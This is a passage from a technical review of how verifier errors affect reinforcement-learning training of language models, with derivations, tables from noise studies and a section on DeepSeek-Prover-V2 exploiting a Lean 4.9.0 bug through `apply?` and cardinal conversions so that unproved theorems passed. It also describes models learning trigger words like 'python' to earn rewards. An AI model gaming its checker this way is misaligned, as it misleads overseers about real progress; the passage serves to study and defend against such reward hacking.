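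Pandit and colleagues offer some support for the idea that checking a proof is easier than writing one. They had three models grade their own solutions and compared the share of steps that each model got right when writing with the share that it graded correctly. On most problems, the second share was higher. A grader that marks every step as correct would get two equal shares without checking anything, because it agrees with the experts only on the steps that were right. The higher second share therefore shows that the models caught some errors, not that checking was easy for them. The best graders in the study were also roughly the best problem-solvers, which makes sense because checking a step justified only by "clearly" can require proving a small theorem.

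Some uses of extra compute make models better graders. In the same study, letting gpt-oss-120B reason for longer raised its balanced score for grading steps from 61.5 to 74.6 out of 100. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. On the Open Proof Corpus, a vote over five runs raised GPT-5's accuracy by 1.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 4.4, but slightly lowered GPT-4.1's.

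These results don't rule out DeepSeek's approach, because it doesn't rely on a majority. In the search that used the most compute, the system kept 64 candidate proofs per problem, had the model analyse each one 64 times, and used the reported flaws to write improved versions. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. Experts then graded the best proofs for 24 problems from three competitions held in 2024 and 2025. They judged 20 problems fully solved, including five of the six from the 2025 IMO, and all 20 proofs had passed every analysis. When the model failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real gaps in its proof.

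This is the best evidence for the reply because people did the marking. But it covers few problems, and the generator's weights were fixed during the search, so it couldn't keep learning which flaws the verifier misses. Choosing among many candidates still favours flawed proofs that the verifier wrongly accepts, so sampling more candidates also helps only up to a point. Extra analyses catch a flaw that the verifier detects one time in ten. If the verifier never detects a kind of flaw, 64 analyses are no better than one, and training rewards the flaws that it never detects.

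It is also unclear how accurate a grader has to be before its rewards do more good than harm. Gupta and Joshi report a rough guide from answer checking, where judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the model they trained worse than it was at the start, and judges with 92% or more improved it. GPT-5's accuracy of 89.3% on the Open Proof Corpus falls between the two.

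## When errors are random: what noise does to learning

A training run can tolerate much more error when the errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the attempt is correct. As long as the verifier is more likely to accept a correct proof than a wrong one, training still moves the prover in the right direction on average. But progress is slower, and on hard theorems it can be much slower.

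### Why the signal shrinks by a factor of J

The verifier accepts a wrong attempt with probability a and a correct one with probability 1 − b, which equals J + a. This gives the formula from the first section, in which R is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one:

expected reward = J × R + a.

The a at the end does reward wrong proofs, but it gives correct proofs the same bonus. Reinforcement learning compares attempts with each other, so a bonus that every attempt gets makes no difference. Suppose a share c of the attempts is correct. The average reward is then Jc + a, and subtracting this baseline leaves

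correct attempt: (J + a) − (Jc + a) = J(1 − c)

wrong attempt: a − (Jc + a) = −Jc.

With a perfect verifier, the two values would be 1 − c and −c. Noise multiplies both by J, and a no longer appears as a separate term. If a = 0.05 and b = 0.2, then J = 0.75, so when half the attempts are correct, a correct one gets +0.375 on average instead of +0.5.

The gradient shrinks in the same way. A policy-gradient method multiplies each attempt's reward by a vector G that points in the direction that makes the attempt more likely, then averages the results. The probabilities of all possible attempts add up to 1, so no change can make all of them more likely, and G averages to zero. The average of reward × G is therefore J times the average of R × G, plus a times zero. This holds even without a baseline, but then a cancels only over many attempts. A baseline removes it from each attempt, which makes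 the updates less erratic. Cai and colleagues prove that if the baseline is the mean of a group of K attempts, including the attempt itself, the expected gradient is also multiplied by 1 − 1/K, which is a loss of about 3% for 32 attempts.

The derivation assumes that a and b are the same for every attempt and that, given whether an attempt is correct, the verdict doesn't depend on how it is written. If the rates vary only from theorem to theorem, each theorem's gradient shrinks by its own J. The rates can also change as the prover improves, so *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) recommends measuring them again whenever the generator changes. The result is exact only when advantages are computed by subtracting the mean alone. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which introduces another factor, as Gupta and Joshi note.

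### The share of wrong answers under GRPO

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what that factor does. Take one problem, and let w be the probability that the model answers it wrongly. For very large groups and small steps, they find that w changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)².

Here η is the learning rate, t counts training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. If the verifier accepts a share q = a + J(1 − w) of the attempts, then σ = √(q(1 − q)).

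J/σ is the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong attempts, because their average rewards differ by J and GRPO divides by σ. One factor of w(1 − w) appears because the model learns by comparing correct attempts with wrong ones, so it needs some of each. The second appears because a probability close to 0 or 1 hardly moves when the model's internal score for an answer changes.

Apart from J, everything on the right is positive (leaving aside the minus sign), so the sign of J decides which way the model goes:

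- If J is above zero, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero.
- If J is zero, there is no systematic change, only random drift.
- If J is below zero, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, and the share of wrong answers grows towards 1.

Rad and colleagues call the change at J = 0 a phase transition. A model that never produces a correct answer stays at w = 1 whatever J is, because there are no correct answers to reinforce. They also consider several kinds of correct and wrong answers, which multiplies the rate by another positive factor and so changes the speed but not the direction.

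The title of their paper refers to their conclusion that, above J = 0, noise changes the rate of learning but not its fate. They also give a rule of thumb that learning slows in proportion to J, so that a verifier with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps. But this leaves out σ, which noise also changes. With a perfect verifier σ would be √(w(1 − w)), so their own equation gives

speed relative to a perfect verifier = J × √(w(1 − w)) / σ.

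With a = 0.05 and b = 0.2 again, the verifier accepts 42.5% of attempts when half are correct, and σ is 0.494, almost the same as the noise-free 0.5. The relative speed is 0.75 × 0.5/0.494, or 76%, so the rule of thumb works well. When only 1% are correct, the verifier accepts 5.75% and σ is 0.233, compared with a noise-free 0.0995. The relative speed is then 32%.

Separating the two kinds of error shows where the extra loss comes from:

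| Share of attempts that are correct | a = 0.05, b = 0.2 | a = 0.05, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% | 40% | 89% |
| 50% | 76% | 95% | 82% |
| 99% | 18% | 97% | 20% |

Wrong acceptances slow learning on hard theorems. GRPO gives a large advantage to a rare acceptance, and even a few wrong acceptances shrink that advantage by making acceptance much less rare. Wrong rejections slow learning on easy theorems in the same way, by shrinking the penalty for a rare failure. Since a prover has most to learn from theorems it seldom proves, a low rate of wrong acceptances (a) usually helps it more than a low rate of wrong rejections (b).

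In a numerical solution of the equation with a = 0.05 and b = 0.2, training takes about twice as long as it would without noise to go from 1% correct to 50%, and about three times as long to go from 50% to 99%. The noisy run then keeps falling further behind, because the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² with a perfect verifier but only 1/t with any wrong rejections.

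Real groups are small, so noise causes a smaller relative slowdown on hard theorems than the equation suggests. If 1% of attempts are correct, 72% of groups of 32 contain no correct attempt. Even a perfect verifier gives no signal on those groups, so learning with one is slower than the equation suggests. Averaging the advantages over all possible groups of 32 gives a relative speed of about 55% instead of 32%.

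### Testing the threshold on code

Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems and groups of eight attempts. Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, supplied the true verdicts, and the experimenters flipped some of them at random. After two passes through the training problems, the model solved these shares of 594 other problems on its first attempt, averaged over five runs:

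| J | a | b | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The results change direction around J = 0, as the equation predicts. They do not confirm that noise leaves the final result unchanged, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind.

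The two runs with J = 0.3 are a useful test of the spread, since both would learn at the same speed if only J mattered. The spread early in training explains the difference between them better than the eventual 1/t² and 1/t rates that Rad and colleagues point to. Those rates favour the run without wrong rejections, which did worse. For a model that starts at 12.8%, the equation gives 52% of noise-free speed when all the errors are wrong rejections and 23% when they are all wrong acceptances. The run with only wrong rejections achieved 40% of the noise-free gain, and the run with only wrong acceptances achieved 23%. The close match for the second run is partly luck, because the problems vary in difficulty, and the run with J = 0.7 achieved 73% of the gain where the same calculation gives 52%.

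Noise can also change the final result of a run if training includes a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards a reference version, usually the one it started from. Noise weakens the effect of the rewards but not of the penalty, so the two balance at a higher share of wrong answers, and more training doesn't lower that share. Rad and colleagues derive this too, but they switched the penalty off in their experiment.

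### Sampling until a proof passes

Developers also use verdicts to choose a proof to keep, and then the important number is the share of accepted proofs that are correct:

c(1 − b) / (c(1 − b) + (1 − c)a).

Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 attempts are correct. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.2, the verifier accepts 80 correct proofs and 495 wrong ones, so only 13.9% of the accepted proofs are correct.

Retrying until a proof passes doesn't improve on this. Each attempt has a 0.8% chance of ending the search with a correct proof, a 4.95% chance of ending it with a wrong one and a 94.25% chance of leading to another attempt. Because these chances are the same every time, the proof that ends the search is correct with probability 0.8/5.75, or 13.9%, however many attempts it takes. Allowing more attempts only makes it more likely that some proof passes.

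Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed the same limit for code. They treated the original unit tests of two programming benchmarks as the verifier and much larger test suites as the truth. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling.

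This is compatible with the earlier finding that a model grader accepted more wrong solutions from stronger generators, because the two results involve different measures. The earlier finding was about a, the share of *wrong* outputs that pass. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of *passing* programs that are wrong, which rises when correct programs are rare, even if a stays the same.

They also assigned a penalty to wrong programs. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, and for weak models it could be zero. It is also zero in the proof example if accepting a wrong proof does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, because the search returns a wrong proof 86% of the time. Varying difficulty makes this worse, because the problems that still have no accepted answer after many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where an accepted answer is least likely to be correct.

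Stroebl and colleagues classify proof checkers as oracles, meaning they never accept a wrong proof. That is nearly true only when the kernel is up to date and the formal statement faithfully expresses the intended theorem.

Expert iteration can do better than 13.9% because it changes the model that writes the proofs. In an idealised version, the new model produces correct and wrong proofs in the same proportions as the accepted ones. Each round then multiplies the odds of a correct proof by (1 − b)/a, which is 16 here:

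| Round | Odds, correct to wrong | Correct share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 16 : 99 | 13.9% |
| 2 | 256 : 99 | 72% |
| 3 | 4,096 : 99 | 98% |

The multiplier is above 1 exactly when 1 − b is greater than a, that is, when J is positive. This is the same threshold as for GRPO.

These figures depend on the verifier making a fresh random decision about every proof in every round. If it did, checking each proof three times and keeping only those that passed every check would also give 98%, without retraining the model. But Lean normally gives the same verdict every time it checks the same file. If the new model only reproduced the accepted proofs, and the verifier accepted all of them again, the share of correct proofs would stay at 13.9%. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) points out that test suites for code behave this way, accepting the same wrong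 programs each time they appear.

### Two ways to correct the reward

If developers know the error rates, they can try to undo the noise. Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. Their backward correction solves the formula for the expected reward for R, which gives the corrected reward

(verdict − a) / J,

where the verdict is 1 or 0. Their forward correction instead multiplies G by b when the verifier accepts an attempt and by −(1 − b) when it rejects one. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.2, the values are:

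| | Uncorrected | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an acceptance | 1 | 1.27 | 0.2 |
| Value of a rejection | 0 | −0.07 | −0.8 |
| Average for a correct attempt | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Average for a wrong attempt | 0.05 | 0 | −0.75 |

The backward correction restores the true reward on average. A correct attempt gets 0.8 × 1.27 − 0.2 × 0.07, which is 1 apart from rounding. The correction needs both error rates, and it divides by J, which multiplies the variance of the reward by 1/J². At J = 0.75 this is a factor of 1.8. But if a and b are both 0.45, J is 0.1 and the factor is 100. An acceptance then counts as 5.5 and a rejection as −4.5, though the true reward is always 0 or 1. A small mistake in the estimated rates also has a much larger effect when J is small.

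The forward correction needs only b and involves no division. On average, a correct attempt gets (1 − b) × b − b × (1 − b) = 0, and a wrong one gets a × b − (1 − a)(1 − b) = −J. So the method acts only on wrong attempts, making them less likely. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, this makes correct attempts more likely, and the expected gradient is again J times the noise-free one. Cai and colleagues estimate b from their appeals during training.

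Neither correction changes the average direction of the gradient, because random noise hadn't changed it. The backward correction multiplies the average gradient by 1/J, as a higher learning rate could. The forward correction only subtracts the constant 1 − b from each verdict, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the constant's contribution to the gradient averages to zero. Any benefit has to come from what the simple theory leaves out, such as small groups, clipping and the KL penalty. For instance, the backward correction restores the balance between the rewards and the KL penalty.

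One obvious way of adding either correction to GRPO has no effect, because GRPO's normalisation cancels the change, as it does with Leanabell-Prover's negative reward for failures. Rewards of 1.27 and −0.07 lead to the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this normalisation and use the corrected values directly, scaled by a number that doesn't depend on the current group. For the backward correction they subtract the mean of the other attempts in the group, and for the forward correction they subtract nothing.

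The forward correction may suit theorem proving less well than answer checking. When only 1% of attempts are correct, the verifier rejects 94% of all attempts, and each rejected attempt gets a value of −0.8. Nearly every update therefore makes whatever the model has just written less likely, and the useful signal is the small difference left after these updates cancel. The mean square of the values is about 11 times what it would be with the average reward as the baseline, so the updates would probably be much noisier.

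### Experiments with maths answers

Cai and colleagues tested the corrections on maths problems with final answers, using four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They flipped the verdicts at random with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, so J was 0.7. They report that both corrections did better than uncorrected training and came close to training on the true verdicts. When they deliberately supplied wrong error rates, the backward correction got worse if the rates were too high, while the forward correction hardly changed.

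Uncorrected noise also damaged abilities unrelated to the training problems. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%, and its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 60.7% to 50.0%. With the forward correction, it scored 74.2% and 61.3%. A verifier with J = 0.7 should only slow learning, so simple random noise can't explain a loss this large.

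The training setup may be part of the explanation. Gupta and Joshi review experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random flips lowered results by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs used a KL penalty and no clipping, and restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points. The comparison by Cai and colleagues has a related weakness. Their corrected runs use the error rates and also skip GRPO's normalisation, but they don't compare these with runs that use uncorrected rewards and skip normalisation, so some of the improvement could come from dropping the normalisation.

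In another test they made b depend on the format of the answer, 0.05 for some formats and 0.45 for others, and kept a at 0.2. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average on six benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2%, and with the forward correction to 31.9%, even though both corrections assume a single value of b. The gains were much smaller with the natural errors of a rule-based checker. There the forward correction, with b estimated during training, beat the uncorrected rules by 1.4 to 2.4 points.

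### How much noise training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, left the rewards uncorrected and varied the noise. They trained on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three unit tests each, and rewarded each program by the share of tests it passed. In their main experiment, they flipped every result in a group of attempts at once, with a fixed probability. For Qwen3 8B, the average score late in training stayed within 1 point of the noise-free score of 89.0% at every tested noise rate up to 20%. It was 1.4 points below the noise-free score at 25% noise and 2.0 points below at 30%, and it dropped substantially at 40%.

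Other papers, including *Checking the Checkers*, cite this work as showing that training tolerates up to 15% noise. The current version goes beyond 15% but does not name a safe threshold, and its estimates are quite uncertain. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Flipping whole groups is an especially mild kind of noise. It turns every advantage into its exact opposite, so with a 10% chance of a flip the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = 80% of the noise-free value. The spread of the rewards doesn't change, so the loss is the same on easy and hard problems. Flipping each attempt separately, which is the kind of noise in the derivation above, has the same J but also changes the spread. Plesner and colleagues compared several kinds at a rate of 10%, and the best scores were:

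| What the noise flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| All results in a group together | 89.1% | 90.0% |
| One test's results across a group | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| All results of a single attempt | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| Each test result separately | 85.4% | 87.5% |

Separate flips lowered results by about 3 to 5 points, while flips shared by a group lowered them by 1.4 at most. Several of these settings had only one or two runs, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the pattern fits the equation. When 90% of attempts are correct, separate flips at a rate of 10% slow learning to about 62% of its noise-free speed, compared with 80% for flips shared by a group.

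The effect of noise also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Lv and colleagues trained models on maths questions and flipped the rewards for a share of them. With 40% flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, even though J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. A positive J therefore does not guarantee that a particular training run will avoid collapse.

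None of these experiments trained a theorem prover, and MBPP is easier than most proof training. Qwen3 8B earned 49% of the available reward on MBPP before any training. On theorems where 1% of attempts succeed, the equation gives a relative speed of only 26% for the same separate flips at a rate of 10%, and most of the rewarded proofs would be wrong.

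## When errors follow a pattern: how a prover learns the checker's mistakes

Most real verifier errors are systematic, such as those caused by a kernel bug, a time limit or a grader that favors a stock phrase. A prover can learn to trigger or avoid these errors, so error rates measured before training don't reliably predict what training will do.

A toy model with made-up numbers shows why. At the start, 1% of a prover's attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts each of these with an independent 80% chance. Another 0.1% of attempts contain one particular flaw that the verifier always misses. The other 98.9% contain other errors, and the verifier rejects them all. It therefore accepts 0.1 of every 99 wrong attempts, so a is about 0.1%. Since b is 20%, J is about 0.80, which looks respectable.

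Now apply the idealised expert iteration from the previous section, in which each new model produces proofs in the same proportions as the accepted ones:

| Round | Correct | Flawed | Wrong in other ways | Accepted by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 0.1% | 98.9% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0% | 82.2% |
| 5 | 76.6% | 23.4% | 0% | 84.7% |
| 11 | 46.2% | 53.8% | 0% | 90.8% |
| 20 | 10.3% | 89.7% | 0% | 97.9% |

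Each round keeps all the flawed proofs but discards a fifth of the correct ones, so the ratio of flawed to correct proofs grows by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25. It starts at 0.1 and passes 1 in round 11. The first round works very well, but every later round makes the prover worse. The developers see only the acceptance rate, which rises throughout.

Random errors at the same two rates would give the same result in round 1. But in round 2, the surviving wrong proofs would again have only a 0.1% chance of passing, leaving more than 6,000 correct proofs for every wrong one. Here they always pass, because every wrong attempt from round 1 on contains the flaw, so a is 100% and J is −0.2.

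Flawed proofs take over only because they pass more reliably than correct ones, some of which the verifier wrongly rejects. If the verifier accepted every correct proof, the ratio of flawed to correct proofs would stay at 0.1, and flawed proofs would stay at 9% of the total. If it always rejected the same correct proofs, such as slow ones, the ratio would stop growing after the first round because those proofs would be gone. A flaw that works on any theorem has a further advantage on theorems the prover can't yet prove, where only flawed proofs pass.

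### Errors built into an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues studied such errors by adding them to a perfect verifier. Their task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, for example 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check the answers exactly, so they could compare the reward with true accuracy throughout training. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using four attempts at each of 64 problems per step. These are the shares of new problems that the models then solved on one attempt:

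| Error built into the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
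| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The paper sorts the outcomes into three groups. Random errors and systematic wrong rejections delay learning. Systematic wrong acceptances cause either a plateau, where learning levels off too low, or a collapse, where the model loses its ability. "Delay" understates the effect in the OLMo run with random rejections, which finished 13.5 points below the clean run. The plateaus may also involve less learning than they appear to, since less random sampling alone raises the untrained Qwen model from 20.6% to 53.3%.

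When the verifier accepted near misses, almost every attempt earned the reward by about step 50. The reward then gave the model little to learn from, but it didn't favor worse attempts either.

The two trigger words had different effects because of what the models wrote along with them. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then did the sum, mostly correctly, while models rewarded for "python" began to write code and invent its output. In one example, the model wrote a correct program for the sum above but gave the result as −33.054 instead of 79.637.

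To predict which way a trigger will go, the paper defines its *conditional advantage*. One takes all the attempts that contain the trigger, computes the advantages they would have had under a perfect verifier, and averages them. A positive value means that attempts with the trigger are better than average. The researchers then repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, including these four:

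| Phrase | Share of attempts at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A phrase that accompanies good work spreads along with it and leads to a plateau. A phrase that accompanies bad work leads to a collapse if it is common at the start, but if it is rare, correct answers displace it before it can take over. Every phrase started in 5% to 15% of attempts, so "rare" here means about one attempt in twenty. A proof-checker exploit would normally be far rarer, and the experiment doesn't cover such cases. In a separate run, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" and trained as if the verifier were perfect.

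The overall error rate was a poor predictor of the outcome. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers than before, but the models trained on it were worse, especially OLMo. A likely reason is that the one-sided rule trained them to overestimate or underestimate.

When the trigger word "python" earned the reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen run began to collapse, then recovered after about step 100. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word. This fits the toy model. A trick rewarded 80% of the time earns more than arithmetic that is right 20% of the time, but less than arithmetic that is right 90% of the time.

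Models learned to avoid wrong rejections even when the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both went on to improve at arithmetic. Models can learn such workarounds only if the verifier accepts some correct answers. According to the paper, rejecting a whole domain leads to a plateau at best.

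Using a correct verifier for one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it for half the steps. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

The main patterns held for three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But every run used the same arithmetic task, with errors the researchers had designed, and they list formal reasoning as an area still to test.

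### Wrong programs that a real test suite accepts

Zhang studied checker errors that nobody had planted. Each Python task in MBPP comes with about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them all. The MBPP+ project added about 105 more tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 tasks, five times with the original tests as the reward and five times with only the extra tests, and changed nothing else. Zhang preregistered the main analyses and the criteria for success before collecting the data.

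After 400 steps, the models trained on the extra tests were ahead by only 0.20 points on 292 other tasks, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. This easily met the preregistered criterion that leaky tests should lower scores by less than 1.5 points, but that margin was generous. Training raised scores by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so a loss of 0.75 points, just outside that interval, would be about a third of the average gain.

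Meanwhile the leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points. Anyone who watched only the reward would have overestimated the model's progress.

Zhang could predict before training which tasks would give false rewards. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share correlated at 0.80 with the share of false rewards during training. On the tasks this check flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the 18 tasks whose tests let through the most faulty programs would remove about half of the false rewards.

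Some of these programs failed only because an extra test was faulty, so Zhang went through all 2,821 programs and concluded that 47.6% were wrong, with an interval from 36% to 61%. Earlier versions of the labelling rules had given 69% and 60%, and two preregistered checks of the labelling method had failed. The paper reports all of this, which makes the final figure easier to trust, although that figure comes from the exploratory part of the study.

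The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. Wrong programs could have become more common, because in 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so wrong programs received all of the positive advantage. Zhang also sampled the untrained models for 11 recurring errors. In nine cases, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted failures as among the trained models', so the tests were letting through mistakes that the models already made before training.

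The findings mostly held for two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B. New 800-step runs with these models also showed no growth. That result is solid for deepseek-coder, but the Llama test would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time. On held-out tasks whose original tests were leaky, the Qwen model trained on leaky tests did 1.6 points worse than its counterpart. That worrying result didn't replicate, since the difference went the other way for deepseek-coder and was too uncertain to interpret for Llama.

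The toy model accounts for both these results and the collapse caused by "python", though they look very different. MBPP's original tests give a correct program and an undetected wrong one the same reward, so nothing favours the wrong one and the ratio between them stays roughly the same. A wrong program for one task is also useless for the next, whereas "python" earned the reward on every problem. The `False.elim` step is closer to "python" in this respect.

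### Where the studies agree

In their review, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error determines the kind of outcome, while the error rate affects only the size of the damage. Random errors mostly slow learning. Wrong acceptances that a model can trigger at will lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that it can't trigger, such as leaky tests or wrong reference answers, cause limited or gradual losses. In one study that replaced reference answers with the model's own typical mistakes, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

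Training can also collapse when nobody has tampered with the verifier. In one study, 5 of 10 runs against a model judge collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers. In another, a program checked answers to logic puzzles by looking only at the final labels, and models learned to list the labels without finding the rule. Their reward and true performance diverged from about step 250.

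The agreement is real but rests on narrow evidence. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and several key results come from a single run or a single pair of model and judge. The review also points out that no theory yet predicts how exploitable errors affect training under GRPO, whereas the equation for J does so for random errors. The review's classification is also partly circular, because it is often unclear whether a model can exploit an error until it has done so.

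By the time the review appeared, a prover had already tricked a proof checker, contrary to an earlier survey the review discusses. That survey argues that verifiable rewards nearly eliminate this kind of cheating because a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

### The `apply?` proofs

In April 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters. The first version of its paper, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), reported a success rate of 88.9% on miniF2F. It also reported that the large model solved 49 problems and the small one 23 on PutnamBench, a set of problems from a hard undergraduate competition.

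The paper noted that the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts the size of a set into a natural number, and presented this as a technique for problems about finite sizes. On 1 May, a participant on the Lean community's forum, Lean Zulip (2025), observed that one of the proofs ignored most of the theorem's assumptions and proved nothing of substance apart from a step that used `apply?`. The participant suspected a mistake in the problem or a bug in DeepSeek's harness.

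The tactic `apply?` searches the library for a lemma that could prove the current goal. People use it while writing a proof and then replace it with one of its suggestions. Here is the core of the small model's proof for a 2005 Putnam problem, slightly simplified:

```lean
calc
  a * b = Cardinal.toNat (a * b) := by simp
  _ ≤ Cardinal.toNat n := by apply?
  _ = n := by simp
```

The problem is to prove that in an n × n grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal, any block of a rows and b columns containing only 1s satisfies ab ≤ n. The first and last lines of the proof only convert numbers to cardinals and back. The whole problem remains to be proved in the middle line, where the proof just calls `apply?`. The proof never uses orthogonality, although the claim is false without it.

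Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain why Lean 4.9.0 failed to flag the incomplete proof. When `apply?` finds no complete proof, it closes the goal with a hidden `sorry`. Lean inserts this "synthetic" kind of `sorry` where something has gone wrong, and treats it as a sign that the user has already been shown an error message. But `apply?` hadn't produced one. Lean would normally still warn about the `sorry` when it added the finished theorem. However, the detour through cardinals caused a second error, in the universe levels that Lean uses to track the sizes of types, and elaboration stopped before that point. Lean reported no errors, and the theorem never reached the kernel.

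The kernel was therefore not at fault. The harness treated the absence of error messages as proof that the theorem was true. Searching the model's text for `sorry` wouldn't have helped either, because the word doesn't appear there.

On 5 May, Jason Rute wrote on Lean Zulip (2025) that DeepSeek should recheck all its claimed proofs. He expected it to lose only one miniF2F solution, less than a percentage point, but was more worried about PutnamBench because, according to the paper, the small model used the trick often. InfoQ (2025) quoted similar concerns from Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three affected proofs, one on miniF2F and two by the small model on PutnamBench. Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0.

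According to Bodla and Yang, DeepSeek also revised its paper to say that the small model exploited a bug in Lean 4.9.0, and to list `apply?` and the cardinal lemmas as signs of this. The technique described in the first version was thus a way of getting unproved theorems accepted. The large model's PutnamBench score also fell slightly, to the 47 problems cited by *Goedel-Prover-V2*. The two PutnamBench proofs identified above came from the small model, so they don't explain that change.

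### Did training amplify the trick?

Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude from this case that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Three proofs can't establish that, because a model that samples thousands of attempts might find the trick by chance, as Zhang's models found programs that passed weak tests.

Bodla and Yang provide more data. They gave three provers the 659 problems of PutnamBench and compared plain sampling with a tree search. The search has the model propose intermediate steps in English, writes complete Lean proofs for each, and spends more attempts on the branches that a model critic rates highly and whose proofs compile. They then listed the axioms behind every accepted proof and removed those that depended on `sorryAx`. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the numbers of solved problems were:

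| Method | Attempts per problem | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

With plain sampling, making four times as many attempts added one real proof and four bogus ones. At 128 attempts, tree search found more real and bogus proofs than plain sampling, but the bogus share was similar, at 43% for tree search and 44% for plain sampling. Bodla and Yang are right not to blame tree search for the higher number of bogus proofs, especially as each figure comes from a single run.

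The audit found no such proofs from the other two provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-7B. It also found none from DeepSeek's model on miniF2F or on two sets of physics problems. These results are evidence against the idea that any prover will find the trick with enough attempts.

This may not have been exactly the same bug. Bodla and Yang used Lean 4.15.0, where the theorem existed and its axiom listing showed `sorryAx`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe Lean dropping the theorem, which would have left no axioms to list. Both Lean versions predate the fix, so a newer version would probably have rejected the proofs without an audit. But the audit would also catch a new bug that left `sorryAx` behind, which is a good reason to run it on every accepted proof, as Bodla and Yang recommend.

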